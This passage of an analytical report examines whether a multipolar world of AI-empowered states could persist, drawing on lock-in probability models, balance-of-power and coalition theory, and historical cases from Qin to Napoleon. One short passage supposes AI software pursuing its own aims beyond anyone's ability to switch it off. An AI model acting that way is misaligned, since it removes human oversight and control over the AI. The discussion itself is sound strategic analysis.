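# Could a balance among AI-empowered powers last?

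## What it would mean for a balance to last

A balance of power exists when none of several independent states is strong enough to subdue the rest. Historians have applied the idea to the Greek cities, the Italian states of the Renaissance, the great powers of Europe from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, and the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. All of those balances ended, some by conquest and the last because the Soviet Union dissolved.

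The prospect of very advanced AI has reopened the question of how long such an arrangement could last. AI might let one state or company pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. It might also remove several of the things that have brought down governments in the past, such as the death of a leader or the disloyalty of an army, and a handful of powers might then keep their positions far longer than any dynasty has. Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) as AI able to perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper is from Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AGI.

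### Who the powers are, and how many

A power is a state, firm or coalition that can defend itself and act independently of the others. States are the obvious candidates. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three-power systems, reports that many scholars count China, Russia and the United States as today's three great powers. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), writes that the dominant military power after AGI could be a country, a company, a coalition of allies or a world government. But a firm would find it hard to defend itself. Even a company with the best AI models in the world is not a power if a government can send police into its data centers and use the company for its own ends.

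A country whose army and ministries run on AI remains the same power as long as the software does what the government wants. If the software began pursuing its own aims and nobody could switch it off, the software would be the power rather than the government.

Students of international relations traditionally call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on whether it has one great power, two, or more. The distinction that matters most for whether a balance can last is between one power and more than one. A multipolar outcome is therefore defined here as any world, including a bipolar one, in which two or more powers of comparable strength coexist and none can subdue all the others. A unipolar outcome is a world in which one power can prevail over all the others combined. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. It excludes the years after 1991, often called America's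 unipolar moment, because the United States could not have conquered Russia without risking its own destruction. Some worlds fit neither definition neatly because the strongest power could beat any single rival but would lose to all of them together. What happens in those worlds depends on whether the weaker powers join forces.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead required depends on the opposition. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* also points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. For example, two states with large nuclear arsenals can each wreck the other without being able to govern it.

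Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the second term, singleton, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a moral code if enough agents followed and enforced it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. The agents inside a singleton can pursue different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

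### Four meanings of stability

People who call a balance stable may mean several things. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) combines some of these meanings, defining a system as stable to the extent that it will probably keep its essential characteristics, with no nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war breaking out. A system often meets some of these conditions but not others. The definition also omits the survival of what the members care about, which matters in the very long run.

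In the most familiar sense, a balance lasts as long as the powers stay at peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other between 1945 and 1991, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the long peace. It ended when the Soviet Union dissolved, so the absence of major war preserved neither that state nor the two-power structure.

The survival of every member is a separate matter, since all of them can survive a great deal of war. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were the great powers of Europe when the wars with revolutionary France began in 1792. All five still existed in 1815, after more than two decades of fighting that killed millions of people.

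A structure can also outlive most of its members. Between 1300 and 1527 the number of Italian city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10, according to figures from the historian Arnold Toynbee that Deutsch and Singer cite. On average, a little under 1% of the remaining states disappeared each year. Italy still had several states in 1527, and none was master of the rest, but this structure had not protected most of the states that existed in 1300.

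Finally, a state may survive while its values change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. China is the clearer example, since the same party has governed the same state throughout. Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms during its long isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

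Whether a balance could last for centuries is mainly a question about its structure, meaning whether there would be at least two comparable powers at every date. The other senses of lasting bear on whether such a balance would be desirable. One that persisted through a major war every fifty years would be undesirable. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular individual or regime. On that view, a balance would have preserved little of importance if all its members came to want something else.

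### Three ways it could go

Barring a catastrophe that destroys everyone, a world of several AI-empowered powers has three possible outcomes. The balance may continue, with each power relying on its own strength and its allies. One power may become dominant, either by conquest or by outgrowing the rest until resistance is pointless. Or the powers may negotiate a permanent settlement that divides power or resources in a way they cannot later undo by force.

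The third ending can be hard to distinguish from the other two. Suppose three powers sign a treaty fixing their borders, and each keeps an army that could fight the other two to a standstill. The treaty can be enforced only by war, so it depends on the balance and will probably last as long as the balance does. Now suppose instead that the three powers build AI systems together to enforce the treaty, and that these systems command more force than any signatory. This world is very likely a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because the enforcer can put down threats to itself and controls the allocation of territory. It might still look multipolar to a visitor, since the three governments go on running their own affairs, but Bostrom explicitly allows for a singleton that does little more than guarantee security in the background and that its inhabitants hardly notice.

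A workable test of whether a balance continues under a treaty is whether each party could leave and still defend itself. If none could, there is a single agency at the top, even if its duties are modest. It still makes sense to call such a treaty a settlement rather than a victory for one side, because the original parties keep the shares they bargained for.

### The argument from time

One reason to doubt that a balance could last forever is that even a small chance of its ending each year can add up over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if society has a fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. Bostrom had similarly argued in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that if civilizations repeatedly collapse and recover, and each cycle has some chance of being the last, the pattern will end with probability one unless that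 chance shrinks to zero fast enough.

Suppose a balance has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real one. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years, it is roughly one in 22,000. A lower annual risk delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. At 0.01% a year, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after 10,000 years instead of 1,000.

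A balance has some chance of lasting forever if the yearly risk of its ending falls fast enough. For small yearly risks, the chance of survival is approximately e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the sum of the yearly risks so far. This chance goes to zero if H grows without limit, but if H levels off, it stays above zero, as Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The first century adds 0.1 to H, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and the total never exceeds 0.2. The chance of lasting forever is then e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82%.

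However, a balance can be certain to end even if the risk falls forever towards zero, as in the second row of the table below.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | 0.005% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% in the first century, then a half, a third, a quarter of that in later centuries, and so on | 75% | 60% | 38% | 0 |
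| 0.1% in the first century, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Constant but unknown, anywhere from 0 to 0.2% | 43% | 5% | 0.05% | 0 |

The last row reflects a point that Ord develops at length. If we do not know the yearly risk, each century of survival is evidence that it was low all along, so our estimate of the risk should fall even though the balance has become no sturdier. This makes survival to 10,000 years about a thousand times more likely than the first row suggests. The effect depends on the possibility that the true risk is very close to zero. If we were sure that the risk exceeded some fixed minimum, the chance of survival would eventually fall exponentially again.

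One weakness of the argument from time is that it needs at least some collapses to be permanent. A yearly risk of collapse shows that each balance will end, but another balance may follow. Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries and then broke up, and several powers took its place. If every dominant power eventually breaks up, the world will alternate between one power and many. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, a dominant institution could last for at least millions of years. It could store its values digitally, with error correction and many backup copies, staff itself with loyal AI systems that do not age, and cheaply watch anyone who might build a rival. They are confident about the storage of values and the suppression of rivals, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the original aims as they learned. If only one collapse in ten were permanent,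 the expected wait for a permanent collapse would be about ten times as long as if all were, ignoring the time between balances.

The other way a balance could last is if the risk falls quickly enough, and there are some reasons to think it might. New technologies are an important cause of upheaval, and they would stop arriving at technological maturity, the point at which essentially all important technologies have been invented. Powers can also use periods of safety to prepare for longer ones. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. But if each term carried a 5% chance of failure, the government would have a 60% chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and a 36% chance of completing twenty, or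 about 10 million. Its chance of survival would keep falling toward zero unless the risk per term also shrank. Lasting is harder for a balance than for a world government, because a single ruler can become safer by disarming everyone else, and the members of a balance cannot each do that to the others.

A balance may be most likely to collapse in its early years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AGI would probably speed up the social and technological processes that lead to wars and shifts of power. If events ran ten times as fast, a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse would become 1%, and the chance of surviving the first century would drop from 90% to 37%. A balance might therefore be unlikely to survive its early period, even if it could last almost indefinitely after that.

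If it did reach that point, the result would be a kind of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They prefer this to the definition in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change, because "impossible" doesn't specify who is trying to change them. MacAskill adds that some of the central cases involve rulers who could change society but never will.

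The balance whose risk halves every century fits the definition well. At the start it has an 82% chance of lasting forever. If it survives 500 years, that chance is above 99%, and the question of whether one power will ever dominate has gradually been all but settled. Lock-in does not require a singleton. One of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples is a future in which many independent groups send out waves of space colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. MacAskill also mentions a "perpetual balance of power" that strong defenses might sustain. In such a world, the existence of several powers is locked in, but their borders, governments and values could all keep changing.

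## Coalitions against the strongest power

Two rivals that each have 30% of the world's military resources can outweigh a power with 40% if they fight together. International relations scholars use "balancing" to mean arming, or allying with others, to stop the strongest power from becoming dominant.

### Why weaker states might combine, and why they might not

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His account starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that draws on Waltz, explains that states under anarchy want to survive and remain independent, so they seek at least security.

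Suppose a weak state that cares more about survival than about spoils must choose between joining the strongest power and joining its opponents. If it joins the strongest power and they win, it is left with a partner it cannot resist. Even if that partner is friendly now, nobody can make it stay friendly. The opponents need the weak state's help more, and no single one of them could dominate it after a victory. The state should therefore prefer the weaker side. Waltz contrasted this with a political party's leadership contest, where people rush to support the likely winner because losing doesn't threaten their existence.

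Balancing still often fails, and free riding is one cause. Suppose five states would each lose 30 units if the leader became dominant, and any four of them can prevent this by contributing 10 each. Each state would most like to be the fifth, which contributes nothing and is still safe. If they all wait for the others, nobody resists. But if all five are needed, free riding makes no sense, because a state that withholds its 10 units loses 30. The problem is worst when there are many small states and none is indispensable.

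Some states side with the likely winner, which scholars call bandwagoning. A state may do this because it borders the strongest power and expects its allies to arrive long after an invasion, or because the strongest power offers it a share of the gains. Each state that changes sides makes resistance less promising for the rest, so a coalition can collapse quickly once a few members leave.

States may also recognize the threat too late. Arms and alliances cost money now, while the danger is uncertain and may be years away. Each year it can seem reasonable to wait one more, until the leader is stronger than all the others combined.

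The record of three-power systems gives balancing some support. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* concludes that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. With only three powers, each ally is indispensable and the threat is fairly easy to identify, advantages that larger systems don't have.

### Two powers or many

Waltz thought that a system with two great powers was more stable than one with several, because each knows its main opponent and neither can leave resistance to somebody else. They balance mostly by building up their own forces, which they control, rather than by relying on allies, who may defect. With five powers, a government has to guess who will fight on which side, and a wrong guess can start a war.

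Deutsch and Singer had argued the opposite in 1964. Two powers have one relationship between them, whereas five have ten, and a country's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another. Each power must also divide its attention among more rivals. In a two-power world, its only rival can get all of it, but in a five-power world, each rival gets a quarter if the attention is divided equally. Deutsch and Singer thought this made an arms race or a war between any two powers less likely. They nevertheless expected systems with many powers to destroy themselves in the long run, since powers disappear and new ones don't reliably replace them.

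*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* complicates both positions, because it finds three-power systems more warlike than two-power or larger ones. Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect more danger when a third power enters. In the standard model of bargaining before a war, two well-informed states that can trust each other to keep a deal always have one they both prefer to fighting, because war destroys things they could have shared. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that this result depends on there being exactly two bargainers. With three, war can happen even if all of them are well informed and can trust each other to keep a deal.

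A simple example (not Gallop's) shows how. Three equal powers are dividing 100 units, and any two of them can seize everything from the third in a war that destroys 10. A pair will accept peace only if it already holds at least 90, so for all three pairs to accept, their holdings must add up to at least 270. But each power belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' holdings always add up to 200. However the units are divided, some pair does better by fighting, unless war would destroy at least a third of the total.

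Historical evidence can't settle the dispute, partly because the one long period with two global great powers was also the first with nuclear weapons. The two sides also have different outcomes in mind. Waltz's argument is mostly about avoiding miscalculation and war. If the question is whether at least two comparable powers will remain in a thousand years, starting with five has an advantage over starting with two, because three could drop out and still leave two.

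### Three powers with 300 units

In the bargaining example, two powers gain by attacking the third, and nothing stops them. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* and Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, both from 1986, offer formal theories of what might stop them.

Suppose three powers hold 300 units of resources. A has 120, B has 100 and C has 80. Resources can change hands, the side with more resources always wins, and fighting uses up no resources. Each power wants above all to survive, and then to get as many units as it can. No power has more than half of the total, but any two together do.

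If A and B threaten C, C can save itself by giving 30 units to A. A then has 150, B has 100 and C has 50. A accepts because it gains 30 units without a fight and B would never knowingly help A get more than half of the total.

The system is now stable. B and C together have 150, the same as A, so neither side can defeat the other. B will not help A take resources from C, because even one more unit would give A more than half the total, and A could then take everything. B will not attack C alone either, because A might seize something while they fought. A could help B absorb C and take nothing for itself, but that would only turn a weaker rival into an equal.

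A threatened power can reach this position while giving up the fewest units by transferring them to its stronger opponent, which needs fewer to get to 150.

| Power under threat | Cheapest transfer | A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 units to A | 150, 100, 50 |
| B | 30 units to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| A | 50 units to B | 70, 150, 80 |

All three powers survive in every row, but their holdings can change a lot. A begins as the strongest but ends as the weakest if B and C move against it first.

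Wagner's game does not allow gifts, but the victim can still survive by fighting one attacker and leaving the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker absorbs territory until it holds nearly half. The attacker that has been fighting must then change sides or become the next victim. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources compared with how fast the others can redirect theirs. More generally, Wagner argues that victims stay independent partly because allies cannot stop each other from taking advantage of the division of the spoils.

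Wagner notes that Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out an alternative, in which C gives one attacker enough to bring it to exactly half of the total. This works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond, so the gift has to be quick or secret. Suppose C has handed over 15 of the 30 units A needs to reach half when B finds out. A then has 135 units and the others have 165, so B can still offer C an alliance on better terms.

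In Wagner's analysis, systems of two, three, four or five powers can all be stable, meaning that no power disappears, and three is in a well-defined sense the most stable number. This is consistent with the finding that three-power systems are unusually warlike, since their members can survive many wars. Wagner also finds that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal, such as a split of 150, 100 and 50.

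States may become less safe when they are better able to make binding agreements. In the 300-unit example, C is protected because A and B cannot trust each other. If they could sign an unbreakable contract under which A took 30 units from C and B took 50, they would have 150 each and C would be gone. C could not bribe A, because A would be bound, and B would not have to fear that A would take more than its share.

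How much protection these theories offer depends on their assumptions. In *The Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2001) derives more than the survival of C. If some coalition is always available to deter any threat, no country loses any resources, even a country the coalition doesn't need. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) claim only that a balance secures every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

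Growth is an especially damaging kind of friction. If A has 150 units and grows by 1% while the others stand still, it has 151.5 against their 150, which ends the freeze. Geography also matters, because a power might have enough resources to tip the balance but be in the wrong place to use them. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) allowed for differences in how well countries can attack and defend from their locations. They found that only particular countries could hold the balance, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

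### Would a winning coalition turn on itself?

Some powers could also use a coalition to outgrow the rest. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If bigger trading blocs grow faster after AGI, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49 until they no longer mattered. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

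*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models when members of a ruling group, such as a junta, stop removing one another. It assumes that any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, that nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on a partner later, and that everybody looks ahead. The removals stop once the remaining coalition is self-enforcing, meaning that no group within it could remove the others and then hold together itself.

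Suppose the members of a group have almost equal power, with no exact ties. A single ruler is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to remove. A group of two is not, because the stronger member removes the weaker. A group of three is self-enforcing because, although any two members could remove the third, the weaker of the two would be removed next and therefore refuses. Groups of four, five and six are not self-enforcing, because three members can form a majority and safely stop at three. In the group of six, these are the three strongest, who together have slightly more than half of the power. In a group of seven, three members are a minority, and any majority of four, five or six would later shrink to three. The members who expect to be removed at that point refuse to join, so the group of seven is self-enforcing.

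Each self-enforcing size is therefore one more than twice the size before it: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. This sequence assumes no exact ties. If the members were exactly equal and a tie protected the defender, two would be safe from each other, and the sequence would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64.

Among Davidson's 100 actors, a coalition of 51 would not hold together. A group of 31 would be a majority of the 51 and could safely remove the other 20, so actors who feared being among the 20 would not join. But a coalition of 63 could remove the remaining 37 and stop there. Foresight therefore prevents an endless series of removals, but some actors could still be removed.

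The result also depends on the number of powers. Three nearly equal powers are safe, but if a fourth appears, any three can remove the other one. If one of the three collapses instead, the stronger survivor can remove the weaker. Companies merge and states break up, so a safe number of powers might not last long.

The three powers with 120, 100 and 80 units would stay at peace under these rules, with no transfers, because if any two combined against the third, the weaker partner would be eliminated next. This outcome differs from the one in Niou and Ordeshook's theory because a coalition here removes its victim completely and cannot accept a payment instead.

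Both theories assume that the larger side always wins. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) keeps most of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's structure but makes the result of a fight uncertain. If the attackers have combined resources *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*<sup>α</sup>/(*a*<sup>α</sup> + *d*<sup>α</sup>). Here α measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. A side with twice the other's resources wins two times in three when α is 1 and 16 times in 17 when α is 4.

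Under this formula, peace among the same three powers breaks down in a different way at each of three values of α. In peace, A, B and C receive 40%, 33.3% and 26.7% of the benefits.

| α | How the peace breaks down | What the attackers can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B and C attack A, then fight each other | B 42.2%, C 27.0% |
| 3 | A and B attack C, then fight each other | A 60.4%, B 35.0% |
| 4 | B attacks A alone, and C joins B | B 59.2%, C 24.3% |

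With α at 2, C joins the attack even though it knows that B will turn on it afterwards and probably win. C's own chance of final victory is just large enough to be worth taking. With α at 4, C would rather have peace, but B can start the war without its consent. C then has a 24.3% chance of final victory if it joins B and a 20.6% chance if it stays out. C's distrust of B no longer prevents the war, because B needs C's help only after the fighting has begun.

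Polborn and Polborn conclude that all three-member distributions of power are unstable for most values of α. Stability requires substantial differences among all three members and an intermediate level of decisiveness. In their model, however, fighting destroys nothing, and a player that wins its first fight enters the next with only its original strength. In the example with α at 2, C gains so little from war that almost any damage would deter it. With α at 4, war would have to destroy about 44% of what the winner gets before B preferred peace. Losses that large are plausible for nuclear powers but less so in a purely economic contest.

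Davidson gives four reasons why fear of setting a precedent may not restrain anyone. The members of a bloc might take the risk knowingly, as the leaders of coups do. They might share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, and expect that no smaller group within the bloc would find a similar cause to unite around. They might use AI to commit themselves never to split. Or the actor that pulls ahead might be a single country, whose government could stop half its own economy from breaking away.

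Davidson finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing of the four. Government power looks stronger, because a country that pulls ahead alone has no partners to betray. It never faces the calculation that stopped the 51, and only outsiders can restrain it. Shared ideology has a worse record, at least among individuals. The seven men who led the Soviet Union after Lenin's death in 1924 belonged to the same revolutionary party, and Polborn and Polborn use them as their main example of allies turning on one another. Democracies might do better, since voters can remove a leader who wants to betray an ally. Binding commitments, if AI makes them possible, would remove the distrust that protects outsiders in both Wagner's theory and Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's. A group of 51 that could not split would have no reason to stop and recruit another 12.

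### How AI changes the problem of forming a coalition

Governments can count an opponent's data centers in satellite photographs, as they count warships, but data centers of the same size may run models of very different ability, and a developer can keep its best model for internal use. A leader also has good reason to be secretive. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computation, which made similar systems much easier for others to build. Secrecy slows imitation and hides the size of the lead, both of which make rivals more likely to respond late.

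Other countries might also have no obvious moment to respond. After an invasion, every neighbor knows who the threat is. But Davidson thinks a country could become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, and such a country would not need to attack anyone or break any international norm. Its trading partners might get richer as it grew, and any government that proposed an alliance against it would be asking voters to give up some of those gains.

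Rivals could have little time to form a coalition against the strongest power. Suppose one power has 40% of the world's resources and the others have 60% between them. If the leader's resources double every 30 years and the others' every 60, the leader overtakes the rest combined after about 35 years. If the leader's resources double every year and the others' every two, this takes about 14 months. The three agreements that aligned Britain, France and Russia before the First World War took 13 years to complete. AI could help diplomats draft and check treaties faster, but legislatures would still have to accept them and armies would have to learn to fight together.

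Countries without frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) may still matter a great deal to the balance. How much they matter depends on both their own size and the gap between the leaders. Suppose two leading powers have 140 and 130 of 300 units of resources, and a group of middle powers has the other 30. No side has a majority alone, but any two sides have one together, so the middle powers can decide the contest with only a tenth of the resources. If the strongest power has 160 units, it has a majority alone, and the middle powers can't change the outcome.

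Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how quickly access to frontier models became political in 2026. In April, the American company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a list of selected users that at first included no firms or governments outside the United States, and the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to extend the list. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Later, the US government's use of export controls temporarily cut off worldwide access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Leicht worries that even short delays could compound, because good models help build better ones and revenue pays for more computing power.

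The middle powers have things to offer in return. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers who could turn AI's designs into robots and other machines, and India has biotechnology plants. Many countries also have sites and electricity for data centers. Their markets are valuable too, and Davidson argues that American AI companies would compete to sell services abroad because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States.

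The value of this leverage depends on how long the leader would need to replace what it lost. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. That would be a powerful threat if recovery took ten years. But if an AI-run economy could double in a year or less, a leader might accept the loss to gain lasting dominance. Leicht agrees that none of these positions is permanent and thinks they give their holders time and money to find the next one. A threat to withhold chips or machines is therefore probably most valuable early on, before the leader has learned to do without them.

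Withholding these supplies would also require the middle powers to cooperate, which again raises the problem of free riding. If South Korea refused to sell memory while its competitors kept selling, it would lose sales with little effect on the leader. Each supplier can also hope to do better by making its own deal. Leicht recommends that middle powers offer sites, funding and electricity for American data centers in exchange for access to the models, and accepts that this involves a degree of geopolitical submission. In balancing theory, this counts as siding with the strongest power. It may be the best policy for each country separately, and the host would at least have the data centers on its own soil. But it also gives the leader more computing power, and if enough countries did the same, they could help it outweigh everyone else.

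## What past systems of states show

Most of the evidence that weaker states combine against the strongest comes from Europe since about 1500, where no state conquered the rest. Kenneth Waltz thought the pattern was universal and that hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others, had always led back to balance. If he was right, a power that became dominant through AI would eventually lose its position to rivals.

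### A test outside Europe

In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth tested this claim with eight case studies of systems that had played no part in forming the theory. Two studies deal with the rise of Rome. The others cover the Middle East under the Assyrian empire from about 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors and their contributors also reported the results that year in an article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*.

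The editors treated a group of states as a system if each had to take the others' behavior into account. One state had hegemony over another if it effectively controlled the other's foreign policy, and a system was hegemonic if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. A system with two or more great powers of roughly equal strength counted as a balance. The editors also looked at how states behaved, since a coalition might form and still lose. They did not count joining the potential hegemon against a more threatening neighbor as balancing.

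Past systems of states repeatedly ended in hegemony. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this partly to free riding, but also to uncertainty about which state was the real threat. Around 200 BC, for example, Rhodes, Pergamon and other Greek states feared Macedon and the Seleucid empire in Asia more than Rome, so they asked Rome for help against them. Rome, which was stronger than either, defeated both in little more than a decade, and by 146 BC it ruled Greece itself.

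A defender of Waltz could reply that all these hegemonies eventually ended. But if the balance can take any number of centuries to return, the theory is very hard to refute, and an eventual return does little to help the states that disappear before then.

One weakness of the test is that it defines hegemony more loosely than this report defines a unipolar outcome. Rome counts as a hegemon even though it never subdued the Parthian empire to its east. In AD 100, none of Rome, Parthia and Han China could have conquered the other two, so the world as a whole still had several powers.

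Eight cases are also very few. If only 69% of systems ended in hegemony, there would still be a one in twenty chance that eight independent systems all did. Two of the studies are about Rome and two are about systems centered on China, so there are closer to six independent cases, and a rate of 61% would give the same chance. Not every attempt at domination succeeded, since the Greek cities kept Persia out. The cases are strong evidence against the claim that balances always form, but they cannot show that hegemony is nearly inevitable.

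In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and found strong grounds in them for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. He thought a weaker version of balance-of-power theory might be saved.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, suggest where a weaker version might apply. They compared coalitions within Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. States in Europe often allied against a potential hegemon. States allied against the leading sea power much less often, and were more likely to ally with it than against it. As that power became more dominant, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want the territory of other great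 powers.

A country that became dominant through growth and trade, as Davidson imagines, would look more like a sea power than a conqueror. Nineteenth-century Britain's neighbors lost little by tolerating its lead at sea, because it could not have occupied the European continent however many ships it had. But failing to oppose the country Davidson imagines would be a mistake if it could later turn its wealth into an army of machines.

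### How Qin conquered its rivals

In the fourth century BC, seven large states dominated the lands around the Yellow and Yangtze rivers. Qin, the westernmost, was not obviously the strongest. From the 350s BC, its minister Shang Yang registered land, extended conscription and transferred much of the local nobles' power to appointed officials. The other states made similar reforms, but Qin carried them further.

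The reforms also increased the gains from conquest, because officials could draw grain and recruits from newly acquired land. In 316 BC, Qin seized the Sichuan basin, and irrigation later made the region a major source of food for Qin's armies.

A simple calculation shows why the yield of conquest matters. Suppose seven states have 10 units of resources each, and one of them conquers the others one by one, with no losses from fighting. If the conqueror keeps 80% of what it takes after paying for garrisons and officials, then after three conquests it has 34 units and outweighs the three remaining states, which have 30 together. If it keeps only 20%, it needs five conquests to outweigh what remains. If holding the conquered lands uses up everything they yield, it never outweighs even the last state, and if holding them takes more than they yield, each conquest makes it weaker.

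Qin's rivals did form coalitions, and some of these coalitions pushed it back. But in 284 BC, Qin joined four other states in attacking Qi, the great power of the east, which then seemed at least as threatening as Qin. They almost destroyed Qi, and it never recovered its former strength. Balancing against Qi had removed a major obstacle to Qin becoming the hegemon.

Qin also worked to keep its enemies apart. It courted distant states while attacking nearby ones, and bribed officials at rival courts. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered the other six states one after another. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out of the fighting and fell last.

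The political scientist Victoria Hui compares this history with Europe's in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). Hui argues that a state seeking domination can exploit free riding among its rivals, since an offer of peace or a share of the spoils may keep one of them neutral. In Hui's view, a more determined coalition might have stopped Qin, and China was not destined to become a single empire.

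Qin's dynasty collapsed after 15 years, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of its territory. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count that China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between Qin's victory and the founding of the republic in 1911. Unity and division each lasted for centuries at a time.

### Why nobody conquered Europe

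Charles V, who became Holy Roman Emperor in 1519, ruled Spain, Austria, the Low Countries and much of Italy. He had inherited most of these lands through his ancestors' well-chosen marriages, and he governed them as separate realms with their own laws and taxes. He therefore could not combine their resources as Qin's kings had combined theirs.

Charles V fought France, the Ottoman Empire and Protestant princes in Germany, and could rarely concentrate on one of them for long. In 1536 the Catholic king of France even allied himself with the Ottoman sultan. When Charles abdicated, he divided his possessions between his son and his brother.

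Hui's explanation relies heavily on how European rulers paid for their wars. They hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but left the state weaker once the debts came due. The Chinese states had instead built administrations that could tax and conscript their own people.

France under Napoleon came closer to the Chinese pattern. It had mass conscription and a centralized administration, and conquest was adding to its strength: about half of the army that invaded Russia in 1812 came from outside France. But a revolt in Spain tied down more than 200,000 French troops, and the Russians retreated instead of making peace. Prussia, which Napoleon had crushed in 1806, reformed its army and returned to the war in 1813 with a conscript force. Britain, safe behind the Channel, helped pay for the coalition that defeated him.

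The historian Ludwig Dehio thought that powers from the margins had preserved the balance in Europe. In his account, each time a state in the center came close to dominating its neighbors, one of these powers brought in resources that the central state had not had to reckon with before. Britain and Russia were on the edge of the European system, and the United States joined from outside it in the twentieth century.

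### How much was geography?

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues asked whether the landscape alone could explain why China unified and Europe did not. Jared Diamond had argued that mountains, forests and indented coasts divided Europe into natural compartments. Critics pointed out that China is more mountainous than Europe, which raised the question of whether the location of the mountains matters.

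The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each 28 kilometers in radius, or about a day's walk. Each begins as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs until AD 1500 in steps of five years. Fertile hexagons are more likely to become involved in border wars. If states with total resources *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> fight over a hexagon, the first wins with probability

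*Y*<sub>1</sub>/(*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *Y*<sub>2</sub>) × 1/(1 + *g*),

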